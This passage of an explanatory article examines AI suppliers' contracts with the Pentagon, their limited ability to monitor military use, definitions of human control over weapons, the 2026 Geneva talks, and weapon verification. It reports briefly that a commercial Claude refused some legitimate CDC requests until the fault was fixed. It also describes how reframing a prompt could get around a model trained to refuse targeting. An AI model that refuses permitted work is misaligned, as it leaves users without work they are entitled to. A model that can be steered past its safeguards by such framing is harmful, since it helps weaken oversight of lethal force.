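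| Supplier | "Any lawful use" | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control of safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Cannot direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | Accepted | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
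| xAI | Accepted | None reported | Not public |

In February, Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. But it later signed the classified deal, one day after more than 580 employees had urged it to refuse. A general-purpose model could still help plan a swarm's attacks, and Google might never find out.

### What a supplier can see or stop

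On a classified network, Anthropic's role ends when it hands over the model. The national security version of Claude comes with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. If an officer connected Claude to a drone and let it choose targets, Anthropic would not be breaking any promise and would probably learn of it from the press, if at all.

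An AI supplier's main technical influence comes before deployment, through training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Developers could likewise train a military model to refuse to choose people or vehicles for attack. However, the model receives only its prompt, so staff could ask it to rank "vehicles of interest" and then send the top result to a weapon.

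OpenAI has kept more control by running its models in the cloud with its own safety software, including classifiers that can flag forbidden requests. Some of its employees have security clearances to work on the system, and they could notice a pattern of misuse and possibly stop it. But a request to rank sixty launcher sites looks the same whether an officer will spend an hour or a minute reviewing each site, so to judge the human oversight, OpenAI would also have to know how the officer uses the answer.

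OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which its contract does not allow. That is true of a drone that has lost its data link, but one with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data center, with no person involved. The wording of the contract and OpenAI's monitoring would then be the only safeguards against this.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk partly because the company might change its model's safeguards, yet OpenAI can update safeguards on a system already in use. The Pentagon accepts this from OpenAI, which has agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes. If the two later disagreed about a particular use, the Pentagon could call OpenAI a risk too, much as Henderson warned in her dissent.

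### Should a supplier refuse a lawful use?

Hegseth's case is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Suppliers with different rules would also leave officers unsure what each program allows. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception. A crew with 27 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Anthropic says its limits concern broad areas of use and not "operational decision-making", and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in military decisions.

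Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's argument about weapons is mainly about reliability. A crane manufacturer can refuse to approve its crane for a load that would tip it over, even if the lift is legal, and it may know things that the buyer does not. Government lawyers unintentionally strengthened this argument in July when they described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has limited ability to evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). A buyer that cannot fully evaluate a product should take its maker's warnings seriously, especially when the maker may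 lose a contract by giving them. The Pentagon responds that Anthropic was also seeking good publicity.

The reliability argument would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. It also does not apply to surveillance, which Amodei objected to partly because the law had fallen behind the technology. An AI company may notice that gap before legislators do, but it has no special authority to decide what the law should be.

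But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it seems, because no general American statute requires a person to approve each strike and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore lets the Pentagon decide much of what is allowed. The democratic objection to Anthropic's position would be far stronger if Congress had set the limits.

A refusal by one supplier also achieves little if its competitors accept. Even Anthropic's terms did not address an officer who approves sixty targets in an hour. A person still formally makes each decision, so this is probably not "lethal autonomous warfare". On the public evidence, Claude's reported work in Iran did not break the terms either.

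### Three formulas for the human role

Governments have not agreed on how much human control is enough, and they describe it in different terms. Many supporters of a treaty use "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which may be live supervision or limits set before launch.

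Suppose a drone without a data link spends two hours searching a forest for missile launchers. The commander chose the forest because surveillance showed no civilian traffic. An hour into the search, police close a nearby bridge, and farm trucks begin driving through the forest.

| Formula | Acceptable at launch? | Acceptable once the trucks arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, read strictly | No, because nobody will judge the particular vehicle before the attack | No |
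| Appropriate human judgment (US) | Yes, if the weapon passed review and the commander's decision was reasonable | Probably, because the commander exercised judgment on the facts known at launch |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | Yes, because the commander set limits suited to an empty forest | Doubtful, because those limits no longer suit the context |

These readings are plausible but not official. An American lawyer could say that a commander should have foreseen the traffic, and some supporters of meaningful control would accept the launch if the area and time were limited enough. The British answer is of little use once a drone without a link is in the air, but before launch it gives planners a reason to shorten the search or add a link for recalling the drone.

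"Involvement" is the loosest of the three terms, as it was in the agreement between Trump and Xi. The Geneva group's 2025 draft combined terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This made the wording easier for governments to accept, but didn't settle whether the drone would be allowed to fly.

### The Geneva decision

The Geneva group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

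In October 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that countries negotiate a draft protocol on AI weapons, to be added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by 2028. His proposal allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on October 29.

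The review conference opened on November 16 and ended on November 21 after an all-night session. More than 100 states wanted new law, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Russia objected, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the conference's failure to agree on a treaty mandate to both Russian and American opposition.

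The conference settled on asking experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. After 13 years of discussing autonomous weapons, states now have a mandate to write rules, but they failed to agree on one for a binding treaty. The Guardian's description of the outcome as a collapse is therefore only partly fair. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls it a minimal consensus.

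The experts still have to decide whether the rules will be binding, which weapons they will cover, whether to ban any outright, and what a human must do. Russia or the United States could block the result again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, without the countries that object. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can still discourage sales of a weapon and make it less respectable, but it does little to reassure a country whose main rival has stayed out. Several European countries bordering Russia or its ally Belarus have recently left the mine ban for that reason.

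### Software outside the talks

Decision-support systems mostly fall outside the Geneva talks because they do not engage targets themselves. But if software sent the targets it selected straight to drones, the program and the drones might together count as an autonomous weapon, which the 2025 draft describes as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other technology. Adding an officer who approves every target could put the combination outside the rules again, even if the officer had no time to check any of the targets.

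The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI more broadly, including software that advises commanders. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The third was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, three weeks before the Iran campaign. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its nonbinding principles, and the United States and China were not among them. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

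The smaller number of endorsements may partly reflect more specific commitments, since a vague statement is easier to sign. But the principles would have been useful to a headquarters preparing thousands of targets. They would be more useful if they included a request for states to publish review times and rejection rates, which would help outsiders distinguish real review from a formality.

### Checking a weapon that software can change

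Arms inspectors often work from samples. If 5 percent of a large stock of missiles carried an illegal extra warhead, inspectors who opened 59 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The sample remains informative for a while, because refitting the other missiles takes time and may be visible. If inspectors found 59 drones set to require an operator's approval, they would learn only how those drones were set that day, because the owner could switch the whole stock to autonomous mode with an update that evening.

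Inspectors can learn more from hardware. A drone with no radio receiver or control cable can't receive commands after launch, so no one can supervise it. A receiver doesn't prove that a drone is supervised, though, because the drone may not use it. A ban on processors powerful enough to recognize targets would be hard to enforce, because the same small computers are sold for civilian use and also help drones navigate.

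States could instead agree limits on things outsiders can observe, such as how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and whether it attacks people. Inspecting recovered drones might also show what they could do, as Ukraine's examination of the V2U did, but would rarely show which mode they were in. States could share their methods for testing and legal review without handing over code. None of these measures would prove that a person approved a given attack, but they would make some violations harder to hide.

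The sealed attack records that Altmann and Sauer proposed come closer to doing so, though a state might forge them. As one safeguard, the state could compute a "hash" of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and deposit it with an international body soon after the attack while keeping the record itself secret. In a dispute, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would recompute the code. A match would show that nobody had edited the record since the deposit, but not that it was accurate or complete. A state could also omit an attack, so inspectors would need to compare the number of deposits with the number of strikes they could confirm from satellite images or wreckage.
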